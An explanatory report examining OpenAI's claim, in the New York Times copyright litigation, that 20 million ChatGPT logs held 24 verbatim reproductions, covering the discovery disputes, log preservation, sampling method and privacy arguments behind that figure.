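# The count of 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million ChatGPT logs as evidence in the New York Times copyright case

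## The lawsuit and the claim that ChatGPT reproduced articles 24 times

Five groups of news publishers are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in federal court in Manhattan. They accuse it of copying millions of their articles without permission to build the chatbot. Some also accuse Microsoft, which financed OpenAI and offers its own chatbot, Copilot. One question in the case is how often ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' articles word for word. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI responded in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that an expert had searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances, a rate of 0.00012%.

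### The parties and the court

The New York Times sued first, on 27 December 2023, according to *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a web page with OpenAI's account of the dispute. In its *Complaint* (2023), the newspaper accused OpenAI and Microsoft of trying to "free-ride" on its journalism by using it to build products that replace it. PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication, lists the other plaintiffs: the Daily News group, which publishes the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the Denver Post and five more papers; Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET, PCMag and Mashable, which joined in April 2025; the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), which runs Mother Jones and Reveal; and The Intercept. In the filings, they are referred to as the news plaintiffs.

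By OpenAI's count, the publishers together claim infringement of more than 10.8 million articles, which the filings call the asserted works. The Times alone accounts for 6,030,928 of them, dated from 1928 to 2024. OpenAI says the publishers' experts place only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million in its training data, and that there is no evidence it copied the rest.

The cases are now part of one multidistrict litigation, a procedure that brings related federal lawsuits before a single judge, in this case Sidney Stein, for pretrial proceedings. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over evidence the other requests. OpenAI had to produce the 20 million conversations in discovery under a ruling of 5 January 2026, which *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (Berg, 2026) reported the same day. Stein is also hearing book authors'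 lawsuits against the same two companies, so the coverage includes figures about both books and news, which matters when interpreting the number 24.

In April 2025, Stein let the publishers' main infringement claims go ahead on complaints that contained over 100 pages of sample outputs, according to Loeb & Loeb's summary of the decision, *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). Those samples showed that ChatGPT could repeat articles, but only the stored conversations could show how often it did so for ordinary users.

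### Summary judgment and fair use

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs each asked Stein for summary judgment, as did the book authors in their own cases (Authors Guild, 2026). Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, which a judge may grant only if the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and the law favours the side that asks. Each side files a list of facts that it says nobody disputes. The count of 24 is item 219 on OpenAI's list, which means that OpenAI claims it is undisputed.

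The publishers filed a 76-page opposition on 23 October (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). The court had still not ruled on 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). Axios expects Stein to decide within months whether the case, or key parts of it, should go to trial in 2027 (*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*).

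Most of the argument concerns fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The statute names four factors for courts to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

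No single factor decides whether a use is fair. Courts applying the first factor mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character and does not merely repeat the original. Courts applying the fourth ask whether the copy can substitute for the original. The rate of word-for-word output is most clearly relevant to this factor, because a chatbot that hardly ever reproduces articles is a poor substitute for their exact text. It could still be a good substitute for reading the news, and the two sides disagree about whether that matters legally.

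In their own brief, PPC Land reports, the publishers ask Stein to hold the defendants liable for copying at five stages: acquiring the articles, training on them, "grounding" answers in them, putting them into outputs, and a fifth stage whose description is redacted. On grounding and outputs, they seek a ruling only against Microsoft. They say Stein can't yet decide those questions against OpenAI because he must first rule on a request to punish the company over its handling of the logs. In that request, The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), the publishers ask the court to find that the logs show "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. If the court grants the request, OpenAI may be unable to use the count of 24.

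### How a language model comes to repeat an article

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that predicts text. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026), written for the books cases, describes how engineers build one. They collect text, up to roughly 18 trillion tokens for the largest disclosed training set of late 2024. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and each distinct token gets a number. During training, the model estimates how likely each possible token is to come next in a stretch of text. An automatic procedure compares that estimate with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more probable. This process repeats through the whole collection.

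Training is meant to teach the model grammar, facts and style well enough that it can continue text it has never seen. Nobody deliberately stores articles in the model. But training rewards accurate prediction of the training text, and the model can predict some passages most accurately by learning their exact wording. This happens most readily when the same words appear many times in the training data, as when dozens of websites carry the same agency story. The model has then memorised the passage, meaning that its parameters hold enough information to reproduce it. The lawyers use the term "regurgitation" for cases where the model reproduces a memorised passage in an answer.

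A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an exact copy is the product of the probabilities at every step. If the model gives the original's next token a probability of 0.5 each time, it will produce 30 correct tokens in a row about once in a billion attempts. At 0.9 per step the chance is about 4%, and at 0.99 it is about 74%. A run of 30 matching tokens therefore hardly ever happens by luck, unless the words are a stock phrase or a quotation that many texts share. It happens when the model gives every token a probability close to 1. This is more likely when a user pastes in the opening of an article, because the model then has the same context that it had in training.

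The publishers argue that a finished model contains copies of their works. Microsoft calls "memorization" a misnomer, saying that people infer it from outputs that resemble the training text, while the model itself consists only of parameters. Both accounts are consistent with ChatGPT reproducing some articles. The count of 24 cannot settle the dispute because it covers only what users received. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copies of articles and uses other safeguards against regurgitation, so a model can contain a passage that never appears in a conversation.

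### Four kinds of use

Arguments about the case often run together four things that the log count bears on very unevenly.

Copying for training takes place inside the company, before anyone uses the model. OpenAI gathers web pages, builds datasets from them and trains on those datasets, and it accepts for the sake of argument that this may have involved entire articles. Conversations that contain no reproduced text, however many there are, cannot be used to rule out this copying or measure its extent. The US government, which filed a brief supporting OpenAI the day before the motions, wants courts to judge internal training separately from public outputs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in a footnote, saying that if the publishers claim a particular answer is too close to an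 article, that claim needs its own infringement analysis.

OpenAI offers the count of 24 as a measure of regurgitation, meaning verbatim output from memory. The memorandum introduces the figure with the statement that the models "are not designed" to regurgitate their training data.

ChatGPT can also repeat text from a web page it has just fetched. OpenAI added web browsing in early 2023. Its lawyers call the function Browse, and the publishers call it retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to OpenAI, the software turns a user's question into a search query and adds context, so a question about when MoMA opens today becomes a query for the New York museum's hours on that date. Microsoft's search engine Bing returns links with short snippets, and ChatGPT requests the pages that look relevant and uses excerpts from them to inform its answer. OpenAI says that users do not see the excerpts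 and that the model limits how many words from any one source may appear. If an answer still repeats a fetched page, that does not prove the model memorised the article, which may have been published after training ended. Text repeated from training and text repeated from a fetched page can look identical in a conversation. In its sentence about the 24 reproductions, OpenAI does not say how many were of each kind.

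The count of 24 excludes paraphrase, which is probably far more common than verbatim reproduction. A search for verbatim text would miss a conversation in which ChatGPT retold a Times investigation paragraph by paragraph in new words. The Times complains that ChatGPT closely summarises its articles as well as quoting them. OpenAI replies that nobody owns facts, and it cites Stein's April 2025 opinion, which held that two works are not substantially similar in law when they share only facts and ideas.

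### What OpenAI's memorandum says

In one sentence on the fourth page of the memorandum, OpenAI writes that its expert searched for asserted works in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs produced in the case and "found only 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation", which it restates as "an alleged regurgitation rate of 0.00012%". The percentage is correct, since 24 divided by 20 million is 0.00012%. "Alleged" is an odd word for a party to use about its own expert's result. Perhaps the lawyers did not want to concede that all 24 matches are regurgitation.

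The rate in the sentence is the number of "instances" divided by the number of conversations, each of which may contain many answers. The sentence gives no minimum length for a verbatim match. A few lines later, the memorandum lists the longest verbatim passages identified as 29 and 43 words. If the 24 instances fall within that limit, they are passages of a sentence or two, not whole articles, and "ChatGPT reproduced 24 articles" would misstate the claim.

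OpenAI also offers an explanation for the count. It says that the models are not built to regurgitate and that safeguards prevent it, then introduces the search result with "Accordingly". But the count alone does not show that the safeguards work, because one would expect the same result if hardly anyone asks ChatGPT for old newspaper articles. OpenAI says elsewhere in the same memorandum that people do not use it for that.

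The expert who found the 24 reproductions worked for OpenAI, as is normal in litigation. The memorandum tries to address concerns about bias by also reporting the rates found by the plaintiffs' experts, which it gives as 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group and lower for the other three plaintiffs. These figures are OpenAI's summaries of its opponents' work, offered in support of its own motion.

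### Two different figures of 24

Microsoft's brief in the books cases, filed the same day, also includes a count of 24, which otherwise has little in common with the ChatGPT count. According to the brief, Shawn Shan, an expert for the authors, reviewed 8.2 million Copilot conversations and found 24 responses with 30 words that matched the authors' works. He found no matches for 202 of the 212 works at issue.

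| | The ChatGPT figure | The Copilot figure |
|---|---|---|
| Filed by | OpenAI, in the news cases | Microsoft, in the books cases |
| Who searched | OpenAI's expert | The book authors' expert |
| Text searched for | The publishers' articles | 212 works by the authors |
| Conversations | 20 million | 8.2 million |
| Test for a match | "Verbatim"; no length given | 30 matching words |
| Result | 24 instances | 24 responses |
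| Stated rate | 0.00012% | 0.00029% |

News coverage makes the two easy to confuse. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) names the Times in its headline and reports the 24 Copilot responses, but Microsoft ties those responses to books in its brief. For news, the article gives a much larger figure of 59,545 Copilot logs that shared at least 16 words with the publishers' content.

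The claim about 24 instances in 20 million ChatGPT logs should be attributed to OpenAI alone, although the cover page of its memorandum is titled "Defendants' Memorandum", as if Microsoft had also written it. The certificate at the end calls the memorandum OpenAI's, and the signature block lists only OpenAI's three law firms, Latham & Watkins, Morrison & Foerster, and Keker, Van Nest & Peters. Microsoft filed its own motion against the Times and the Daily News group, signed by Annette Hurst of Orrick. MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026) summarises the brief behind that motion, which argues that training is a new kind of use, that publishers can opt out of web grounding, and that no evidence shows Microsoft's products replace their works. The summary mentions no count of ChatGPT conversations.

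## How the publishers obtained 20 million conversations

The publishers first asked OpenAI for ChatGPT conversations in May 2024, five months after the Times sued. They requested "query, session, and chat logs" related to their articles, with each user's question paired with the answer. A log is the stored record of one conversation. The publishers did not get a version they could usefully search until January 2026, after a long dispute over how many conversations OpenAI should hand over and who should search them.

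### Deleted conversations and the preservation order

OpenAI replied to the 2024 requests that it could not readily search its logs. In a December 2025 brief to Judge Stein, OpenAI (2025) said that ChatGPT users hold hundreds of millions of conversations a month, and that it compresses the records before moving them to long-term storage, which leaves only a few details, such as the date, searchable. To find every conversation that mentions The New York Times, OpenAI said, it would first have to decompress billions of records, so it proposed to decompress only a sample. In their request for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI could already search large sets of conversations and hid this from them.

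While the two sides negotiated, OpenAI kept deleting conversations that users had asked it to delete or had marked as temporary. The Times had written in January 2024 that OpenAI must keep ChatGPT's output as evidence. OpenAI replied in February that it would continue following its privacy policies and that keeping everything indefinitely was not feasible. According to OpenAI, the Times did not object until December.

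In January 2025, the Times and the Daily News group asked Magistrate Judge Wang to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. She refused but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI never gave her a clear answer, and in May the publishers submitted figures suggesting that it had deleted a significant number of conversations. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output data that it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

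OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused on 16 May, partly because she doubted its assumption that the conversations it deleted were much like those it kept, so that a sample of the remaining ones would represent both. She repeated a hypothetical from the January hearing, in which a user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to erase everything. If such users delete their conversations more often than others do, a sample of what remains will contain too few copies of articles. The same concern applies to the count of 24, because OpenAI's expert could search only conversations that still existed.

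OpenAI called this speculation. In its brief of 23 May, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers had not identified a single ordinary user who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall, let alone one who had then deleted the evidence. It compared the order to forbidding all Gmail users to delete emails in case some of them had copied an article. It also said that it stored over 60 billion records and that full compliance would require rebuilding parts of its data systems.

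In the brief, OpenAI also offered to draw two random, anonymised samples, one from the conversations it normally kept and one from those plus the conversations it would normally have deleted. The publishers could then check whether the second sample contained more copies of their work. OpenAI made the offer conditional on ending the preservation order, and the publishers rejected it. This was a missed opportunity, because both sides could have measured the effect of deletion instead of guessing at it, at least for conversations deleted after May 2025. OpenAI says it cannot recover earlier ones.

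Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This inference allowed Wang to guard against the possibility, but it did not establish that there were many such users. On its web page about the case, OpenAI says it has since restored users' control over their chats.

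### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The parties began arguing about the number of logs in the same weeks. OpenAI says on its web page that the Times "demanded" 1.4 billion private conversations in May 2025. In its court brief, it says more mildly that the publishers proposed a sampling method on 20 May that would have involved more than 1.4 billion logs. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. In July, the publishers asked Wang to order 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that every extra record would add to the computing and engineering work.

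The publishers and their expert supported their request with an estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would contain relevant output. The last column of the table shows that estimate applied to each proposal.

| Proposal | Made by | Conversations | Relevant conversations expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Publishers | 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | 20 million | 200 to 1,200 |
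| July 2025 | Publishers | 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 |

Measuring something this rare precisely takes a large sample. OpenAI had based its earlier sampling proposals on Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size. The formula is *n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*², where *p* is the expected share, *e* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. If the true share is 0.006%, estimating it to within a tenth of its value takes about 6.4 million conversations. If the share is 0.001%, the same precision takes about 38 million. A sample of 20 million was therefore a defensible size for the rates that the publishers expected. It is harder to defend for a much lower rate, and OpenAI's eventual count of 24 is far below even the 200 at the bottom of the publishers' range. But the two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because a conversation could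 be relevant to the publishers' claims without containing a verbatim copy.

In August 2025, the publishers accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million conversations. They say they did so as a first step, so that they could start work, and that they reserved the right to ask for more logs to make the sample truly representative. The publishers chose the conversations themselves, although some accounts call the sample OpenAI's. They picked nearly 20 million from a list of metadata that OpenAI had supplied months earlier, without seeing the text of any of them, and sent OpenAI a list of the ones to retrieve. OpenAI later replaced some of the conversations on that list.

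Before anyone outside the company could see the conversations, OpenAI also had to de-identify them by removing or masking names and other details that could identify a user. Vincent Monaco, the OpenAI representative who gave sworn statements about its data, estimated at the start of August that this would take three to four weeks. OpenAI was still working on it in mid-November.

### Who would run the search

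On 14 October, the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to handing over the whole sample. OpenAI refused, saying it would help them find the relevant conversations and produce those. The next day, the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to produce the whole sample and accused it of going back on an agreement. OpenAI denied that there was such an agreement. It said the two sides had settled on a sample to search but had never discussed which conversations in it the publishers would receive.

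OpenAI proposed its alternative on 30 October. The parties would agree on search terms and look for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that appear in both a conversation and an article. OpenAI would hand over the conversations that matched. For the rest, it would provide the results of classifiers, programs that sort conversations by topic or purpose, so that the publishers could learn how people use ChatGPT without reading what they wrote. In its first objection to Stein, in November, OpenAI (2025) added that the publishers had never requested more than this, since their written requests covered only logs "related to" their content.

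OpenAI also argued that by estimating that at most 0.006% of conversations were relevant, the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% were not. In a letter to Wang on 12 November, the News Plaintiffs (2025) denied conceding this. They cited OpenAI's own research, which they said suggested that 14% to 24% of users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes, the kind of material they publish. OpenAI (2025) replied two days later that asking ChatGPT how to poach an egg does not make a conversation relevant to a newspaper's copyright claim.

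The lower percentage estimates how often ChatGPT's answers contain material that supports an infringement claim. The higher one estimates how often people go to ChatGPT for something they might otherwise have looked up on a publisher's website, which matters for the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. A publisher with only the matching conversations could investigate the first of these but would have to rely on OpenAI's classifiers for the second.

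The choice also affected how far anyone could check a count of verbatim copies. Whoever runs the search decides how many words in a row make a match and whether one changed word breaks the run. The longest verbatim passage that OpenAI's memorandum mentions has 43 words, so a search for runs of 50 might have returned nothing. Under OpenAI's plan the parties would have agreed on the search terms, so OpenAI would not have had full control of the search. But the publishers would have received only what the agreed search found, and to find what a search missed, someone has to search the conversations that did not match using a different rule.

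Calculating how often ChatGPT copies an article when a user asks about the news also requires the non-matching conversations, because someone has to find all the conversations about news, and most of those will contain no copied text. Calculating the share of all 20 million conversations that contain a match requires only the number of matches and the total.

The publishers' stated objection was narrower and relied on the protection for "work product", which lets lawyers keep their case preparation from the other side. A list of search terms can reveal what the lawyers are looking for and why. OpenAI replied that the parties had already exchanged search terms and n-gram searches for other evidence in the case without anyone raising this problem. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) takes a harsher view of OpenAI's plan, suggesting that the company had assumed it could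 control what the logs would reveal.

### Judge Wang's reasons for ordering the whole sample

Wang sided with the publishers in a two-page order dated 7 November 2025. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken an agreement, because she thought full production appropriate either way. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why two safeguards would fail to protect its users: the de-identification of all 20 million conversations, and the existing protective order, which restricts who may see confidential evidence and what they may do with it. She gave OpenAI until 14 November, or until seven days after it finished de-identifying the logs, to produce them.

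Wang also relied on a California lawsuit in which Concord and other music publishers are suing Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Judge Susan van Keulen had heard competing proposals from both sides' experts and chosen a sample of five million records. In August 2025, she directed Anthropic to produce all of them. OpenAI's lawyers had cited the case to Wang in May as the "most pertinent and relevant" one on how to sample chatbot data. Wang asked why it should not also guide her on what to do with the sample.

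OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered. It had offered the five million records without filtering them for relevance, so van Keulen never had to decide whether she could force a company to do so. The records were also smaller, since each was a single prompt with its answer, while each of the 20 million ChatGPT logs was an entire conversation. The publishers replied that neither difference explained why the safeguards were inadequate, and noted that the law firm Latham & Watkins represented both companies. OpenAI has the stronger argument about precedent, because one company's consent does little to establish what a court may impose on another. But Anthropic, a competitor with similar obligations to its users, was prepared to hand over a complete sample under a protective order.

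In early December, Wang refused to reconsider and gave fuller reasons. She found all 20 million conversations relevant, because those that reproduced articles in whole or in part bore on the publishers' claims and the rest bore on OpenAI's defence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) also reports her view that logs without any of the publishers' content could matter to fair use. OpenAI could not easily contest this, because it acknowledged in its own brief that its defences rest partly on people mostly using ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the publishers' works. Those unrelated conversations are the best evidence for that claim, and the publishers were entitled to test it.

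US civil procedure requires discovery to be proportional as well as relevant, meaning that the value of the evidence must justify the burden of producing it. OpenAI had complained that the November order did not discuss proportionality. Wang now found the burden minimal. She called the privacy concerns sincere but thought they were adequately addressed by the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order.

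Wang also wondered in a footnote why OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying the entire sample if it had never meant to hand it over. She suggested that OpenAI had either changed its mind or done the work as a tactic, and that neither "bode well for OpenAI". OpenAI's explanation was that it always de-identifies conversations before analysing their content, even for its own research. On 4 December, Wang directed OpenAI to give the same 20 million conversations to the book authors.

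### The privacy objection

OpenAI took the dispute to Stein and described the production as one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a US district court had ever ordered. People use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money. The users in the sample were not parties to the lawsuit and had no chance to object.

OpenAI's most substantial point was that de-identification has limits. The process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. According to two sworn statements that OpenAI says nobody rebutted, it was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, confidential source code or a trading strategy. Such details can also reveal who wrote them. OpenAI gave the example of AOL, which in 2006 published the search queries of 650,000 users without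 their names. Two Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches alone.

The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* makes the same criticism of Wang's first order from outside the case. It dismisses both of her safeguards and argues that researchers can link much of almost any "anonymised" dataset to real people with a little work.

OpenAI also accused Wang of applying a double standard. It had asked for 82,150 logs of the Times's use of OpenAI's models. The Times objected that the request was disproportionate and invoked the protection for journalists' confidential material, and Wang declined to order the Times to produce the logs. OpenAI asked why private information that identifies no one should be protected from discovery when a party to the lawsuit wrote it, but not when someone outside the case did.

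OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision of the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Stein. The trial judge in that case had ordered defendants to give the Securities and Exchange Commission thousands of wiretapped phone calls. The appeals court held that he had gone too far by not limiting the order to relevant conversations. It added that a protective order was not enough, because it would not prevent the initial disclosure. OpenAI argued that Wang had made the same mistake and had also ignored a less intrusive way to get the evidence.

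The publishers called all this a pretext. They noted that OpenAI had published a statement attacking the Times's "invasion of user privacy" within moments of asking Wang to reconsider. They wrote that only a small group bound by confidentiality would see the logs, and that OpenAI had no reason to think any of them would break the rules.

OpenAI's privacy objection could be valid even if the company also had a motive to withhold damaging evidence. It was right that conversations still contain a great deal of private material after names are masked. The AOL comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because AOL published its data on the internet, while OpenAI was to give the logs to lawyers and experts under court supervision. This restricted access makes it less likely that someone will identify a user and cause harm, but it doesn't help users who object to any stranger reading their conversations.

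Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. A district judge may overturn this kind of ruling by a magistrate judge only if it is clearly mistaken or contrary to law. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), Stein found that it was neither and that Wang had adequately balanced privacy against relevance. He distinguished *Rajaratnam*, in which the government had recorded people's calls. ChatGPT's users had a weaker claim to privacy, he reasoned, because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business.

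ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein also rejected the complaint about OpenAI's search proposal. He wrote that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order "the least burdensome discovery possible". Wang could therefore choose full production even if a search would have exposed fewer people.

The count of 24 supports OpenAI's case more strongly because the company lost the argument over the logs. If it had won, the publishers' experts would have had only the conversations that the agreed search picked out, and the low rates that OpenAI now cites from them would be much weaker support.

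### Two productions and 88 million older conversations

The publishers already had a version of the sample when Stein ruled. Wang had refused on 10 December to suspend her orders during the appeal, and OpenAI produced the conversations on 15 December. It had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. OpenAI had warned in November that it would mask more heavily if it had to hand over everything, because it had designed its original process expecting the publishers to see only a small, relevant subset. At a hearing on 15 January, Wang said that the extra layers of redaction had made the data "unusable".

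OpenAI supplied a second version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026. The publishers say this was a week before fact discovery ended, and that the remaining redactions still hampered their searches. OpenAI says it provided the data under controls designed to prevent the Times from copying or printing material not directly relevant to the case.

Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the publishers were meanwhile seeking sanctions against OpenAI and access to potentially millions of deleted chats. At the end of January, after questioning Monaco under oath, they asked for a collection of 78 million conversations that OpenAI had assembled for its own use by June 2023. OpenAI objected that such collections were incomplete and unrepresentative, and that the publishers would gain nothing from them because they came from the same body of data as the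 sample of 20 million.

On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as anonymous and "recently discovered", and reports that Wang left the privacy arrangements to a confidential settlement conference. The total apparently combines the 78 million with another 10 million that the publishers mention in their sanctions motion. In May, OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million had been available to them since April 2025, on a computer it had set up for inspecting training data. The publishers say that OpenAI had either overlooked the data or buried it there.

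The 88 million conversations are valuable because of their age. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block the regurgitation of books and news articles. If users were asking for articles at all, verbatim copies should be more common in these conversations than in later ones. OpenAI's count of 24 covers only the 20 million sample, so it leaves out any of the 88 million that are not also in that sample.

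## Which conversations the sample contains and which it leaves out

OpenAI's expert counted copies in 20 million conversations, and OpenAI uses that count to make a claim about ChatGPT as a whole. In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) told Judge Stein that the two sides had agreed to use a sample to draw "statistically significant conclusions" about all past conversations. To support such conclusions, the sample must come from a list that covers every kind of use in question, and each conversation on the list must have a known chance of selection. Any conversations lost before the search must also contain copied text about as often as those that remain. A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not correct for leaving out conversations that could never have been selected.

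### How the publishers selected the conversations

The publishers chose the conversations from metadata that OpenAI gave them. Lillian Dai, a consultant for the publishers, described what appears to be the same metadata in a declaration attached to the News Plaintiffs' *Request for Permission to File Supplemental Letter* (2025). The metadata covered only conversations that OpenAI still had, from the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT between 9 December 2022 and 19 December 2024. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, so its first nine days are missing, but that gap is too short to matter much.

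It is less clear how the publishers chose their 20 million conversations from that list. OpenAI said that the conversations were "randomly sampled" from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The News Plaintiffs say that the sample was carefully selected to represent ChatGPT's output as fully as possible. Both descriptions could be true, since a common method is to divide a list into groups, such as months, and draw at random within each. But the public record does not show whether the publishers did this, whether they took the same number of conversations from every month or more from the busier ones, or whether they took account of which model wrote the answers.

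The sampling method affects the count if copying was more common at some times than at others. Suppose conversations from the first six months contained copied articles ten times as often as later ones. A sample drawn evenly over 24 months would take a quarter of its conversations from those six months, and its overall rate would be 3.25 times the later rate. A sample drawn in proportion to use might take only 5% from them, because ChatGPT had fewer users then, and its overall rate would be 1.45 times the later rate. The even sample would therefore contain more than twice as many copies as a proportional sample of the same size.

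If a sample overrepresents some months, analysts can correct for this by weighting each month by its share of actual use. OpenAI's rate of 0.00012% includes no such correction, so it is misleading unless the publishers sampled each month in proportion to use.

At least nobody could pick conversations by their content, because the publishers saw only metadata and OpenAI did not choose the original list.

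The size of the sample is slightly uncertain. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Wang mentioned 15.4 million logs while discussing the first version that OpenAI produced. The News Plaintiffs quote the remark without explaining it, and both sides otherwise use 20 million. If the sample contained 15.4 million logs, 24 instances would be a rate of 0.00016%.

### Products, deleted chats and later models

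The sample covers only consumer ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law, it excludes customers who use the Enterprise, Edu and Business versions of ChatGPT, as well as those who use the application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends text to OpenAI's models and receives answers.

The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs, and they report OpenAI's position that it does not possess or control its enterprise logs. They also say that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples of copying attached to the newspaper's complaint, which would mean it still had some of those logs then. Some business customers restrict what OpenAI may store. According to OpenAI, The New York Times was one of them, and its June 2023 agreement barred OpenAI from keeping certain conversations.

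It is hard to guess whether the missing products would show more copying or less. OpenAI writes that regurgitation happens when someone gives a model the start of a memorised passage and asks it to continue, typically with customised settings. Developers using the API have more control over such settings than ordinary ChatGPT users do. But a shop that uses the API to sort customer complaints will never produce a news article. Consumer conversations are the right place to look for whether members of the public read the Times through ChatGPT, but they don't show what happens when a company builds a news service on the API.

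Within consumer ChatGPT, the list contained only conversations that OpenAI had kept, so it left out deleted conversations, "Temporary Chat" conversations, and those of users who had told ChatGPT not to save their history. The News Plaintiffs say these number in the billions. OpenAI told them the exact share, but the public copy of their motion omits it, along with Dai's observations about how much OpenAI was deleting in the month after the Times sued.

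If 2 billion to 15 billion records were deleted, they would make up roughly 3% to 20% of the total when added to the 60 billion that OpenAI stored in May 2025.

OpenAI argued that it was keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the small number it had destroyed could not make much difference to the publishers' case. This would be a good argument if the deleted conversations resembled the rest. In *Order*, Wang (2025) encouraged the parties to propose a way to check whether conversations marked for deletion differed "in any material way" from the others.

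She later ordered what the News Plaintiffs call a spoliation sampling exercise. (Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep.) For this exercise, OpenAI searched its "30-day tables", where it holds recent conversations in searchable form before it deletes or compresses them. The publishers describe the results in their motion, but that passage is blacked out too, so outside readers cannot use what may well be the best evidence on whether deleted conversations contain more copied articles.

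The sample also stops in November 2024. That end date is reasonable for the lawsuit, which OpenAI says concerns seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. It is a problem when people quote the rate as a fact about ChatGPT today, because the sample has no conversations with models released since then, such as GPT-5.2. Those models might memorise more of their training data or have better safeguards against repeating it, and we can't tell which from conversations in 2023 and 2024.

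### The conversations that OpenAI replaced

The publishers sent OpenAI their list of conversations in August 2025. By the time OpenAI retrieved them, some were missing. The publishers allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations, or 5% of the sample, because it had kept deleting conversations while Wang's preservation order was in force. In January 2026, OpenAI's lawyers told the publishers by email that it had replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error". The publishers put the total at 10% of the sample, or "over two million" conversations.

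The two groups the publishers itemise add up to slightly less than that. One million plus 731,402 is about 1.73 million conversations, or 8.7% of the 20 million. To reach two million, the first group would need about 1.27 million conversations, or 6.3% of the sample rather than 5%. Elsewhere in the motion, the publishers call the second group "another 5%", although 731,402 is only 3.7%. They may have rounded up, or non-public parts of the motion may explain the difference. "Between 1.7 and 2 million" is a safer description than "over two million".

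The New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs, reported in *Newspapers seek sanctions over allegations OpenAI deleted key evidence* that the replaced logs contained information that the news organisations believe came from their journalists' work. But the publishers had never seen the text of those logs, so they could not have known what was in them, though they could have had statistical reasons to suspect that the lost conversations were unusual.

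OpenAI has given only a partial explanation in public. Its representative, Vincent Monaco, testified about how the processing error occurred, but the public copy of the motion leaves out his account. OpenAI has argued since May 2025 that users, not the company, chose to delete conversations. It also told the court then that it had begun storing certain conversations in a separate database to comply with the order. But the publishers say Monaco's later testimony shows that OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be hard and took no steps to do so.

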